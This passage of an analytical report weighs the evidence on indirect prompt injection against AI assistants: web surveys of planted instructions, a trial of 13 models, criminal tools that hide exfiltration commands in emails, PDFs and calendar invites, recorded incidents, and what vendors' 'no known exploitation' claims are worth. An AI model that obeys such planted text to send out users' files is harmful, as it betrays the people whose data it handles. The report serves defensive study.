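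In a larger dataset than Sewani's, Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of planted instructions. Most of those templates were complaints, traps or jokes, which site owners could easily copy from one another. This suggests that copying explains the wording shared between sites, whereas Sewani infers from it that attackers have organised tools. Sewani also lists hidden text that redirects users to another site among the most widely deployed patterns, but Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of what seems to be the same wording, all on one host.

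Google reports that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the totals, the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Khodayari and colleagues checked old Internet Archive copies of the pages in their sample. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction. This shows that many of the instructions last, but not that they are becoming more common, because the sample excluded any page whose owner removed the text before October 2025.

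These searches look for familiar phrases, so they would also miss an attack like EchoLeak, which worked against Copilot with an email that read like an office request and did not mention AI. A site can also show its instructions only to AI visitors, as Paul's imaginary coffee shop did. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and no public archive contains private mailboxes or shared company files. Someone who wanted Priya's salary file would probably email her rather than put instructions on a public page and wait for her assistant to find it.

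### Whether the instructions on the web would work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested some of the instructions they had found by asking 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each with a different planted instruction. Each model saw every page in four forms, from plain text to the full data sent by the server. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

Models followed the instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its HTML, which often shows that the text was hidden from human readers. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of trials. A developer who reduces a page to plain text to save space therefore also removes a clue that something is wrong.

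Part of the apparent improvement came from trials that failed. The code was often too long for a model's input limit, and 20% of the HTML trials ended in an error, so the model neither followed the planted instruction nor summarised the page. In six trials, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by warning the user and then switching to German.

The closed commercial models in the test followed the planted instructions in 5 of 800 trials. These models had no tools or private data, so a successful injection could only change a summary. Most of the instructions were also crude, so the results are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do. The results do suggest that an assistant built on a strong model would ignore nearly all the instructions now planted on the open web.

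### Tools for sale to criminals

Criminals have begun to sell tools for attacks through emails and files that web searches can't cover. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report from the email security company Proofpoint, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that write planted instructions. The programs produced emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, and subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

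One generated an ordinary-looking email with a second message in white text on a white background. Another produced a harmless-looking confidentiality agreement as a PDF that contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. A service that checks files with many virus scanners reported nothing wrong because the file contained no malicious code. Proofpoint doubted that an assistant would process text in the part of the file that held the instruction.

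The calendar tool put its instructions in the meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, and its text instructed the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. Attackers could also plant text in the written descriptions of images in web advertisements. Reading only reputable sites would not fully protect a user, because many such sites show third-party advertisements.

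These tools supply the planted text, which is only one of Willison's three conditions. The buyer still needs a victim whose assistant can reach valuable files and send them out. In Proofpoint's examples, the text is an instruction to email or upload the files, so the victim would have a chance to stop the theft if the product required approval for those actions. Most of the work on EchoLeak and ReLeak went into finding an outbound channel that the vendor had overlooked, which these tools do not supply.

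Buyers also can't be sure that the programs work. Rapid7 (2026) notes that there has been little independent verification of what GhostGPT, another AI tool sold to criminals, can do. Proofpoint calls the methods it found experimental and says it had not seen them used regularly or at large scale. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people directly still works so well. In November, Underhill (2026) summarised Proofpoint's findings in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* and noted that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

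The advertisements are still better evidence of criminal intent than anything in the web searches. They show sellers who expect buyers, and instructions aimed at spreadsheets, financial data and passwords.

### Recorded incidents

Brodt and colleagues catalogued 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They list data theft among the outcomes of 20, including EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and the attack on Slack AI. Nearly all 36 are demonstrations by researchers. Only one has a stated financial loss. In November 2024, someone obtained $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, by writing to it directly. This was neither an indirect prompt injection nor a theft of a user's private data.

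According to the catalogue, attacks have become more complex, as measured by how many of seven stages each one passed through, from entry to final harm. The abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while a later table adds up to 22. More importantly, the catalogue covers prominent published work, and successful thieves have no reason to publish. The growing number of complex attacks may therefore partly reflect more researchers studying the subject.

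It also can't show whether consumer or enterprise products are attacked more often. For instance, it classifies Reprompt as an attack on an enterprise product, though Varonis demonstrated the attack on Copilot Personal, a consumer product.

The catalogue lists no criminal theft of a user's data through planted text, for either consumer or enterprise assistants. The companies involved knew of no exploitation of CoSnitch or ShadowLeak, which affected consumer assistants, and of no victims of the Slack AI flaw, EchoLeak or ReLeak, which affected enterprise assistants. A fault in Asana's connector put real customers' data at risk, but it involved no planted text.

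### What "no known exploitation" is worth

How much a vendor's statement tells us depends on whether the vendor would have noticed a theft. Suppose there was an even chance that someone had exploited a certain flaw, and the vendor's logs would reveal four out of five such cases. If the vendor searches the logs and finds nothing, the chance that someone exploited the flaw falls to

**(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%**

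If the logs would reveal only one case in ten, the chance falls from 50% to 47%. The vendor could publish the same statement in both situations.

Some of these attacks leave much better logs than others. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's own servers sent the data to the attacker, so OpenAI could in principle have searched its records for similar requests. Copilot's audit log did not record changes to memory, so searching it could not have found an instruction planted in memory. A company that deletes records after a few months also loses evidence of older attacks, and several of these flaws may have existed long before anyone reported them.

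Victims are unlikely to supply the missing evidence. Someone whose bank account is emptied after a login code leaks will probably suspect a fake website or a stolen password, especially if the assistant's summary looked normal. A company that finds its customer list on a criminal forum has many other possible causes to investigate before it considers an email that an employee never opened.

Several such statements together are stronger evidence than one. If criminals had exploited all of the Slack AI flaw, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, and each case had a 50% chance of becoming known, there would be only a 3% chance that none did. With a 20% chance for each, it would be 33%. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against widespread theft that is fairly easy to detect, but little evidence against a few quiet thefts from chosen targets. Even the evidence against widespread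 theft is weaker than these figures suggest, because they assume the cases are independent, and the same missing logs could hide several of the attacks.

The statements also cover only the period before publication, so they don't show whether anyone copied a published method before the vendor fixed the flaw.

Vendors could make these notices more informative by saying which logs they searched, how far back the logs went and what a theft would have looked like in them. In a theft like Maria's, the data leaves through the user's own browser, so the vendor may have no record of the request that carried it.
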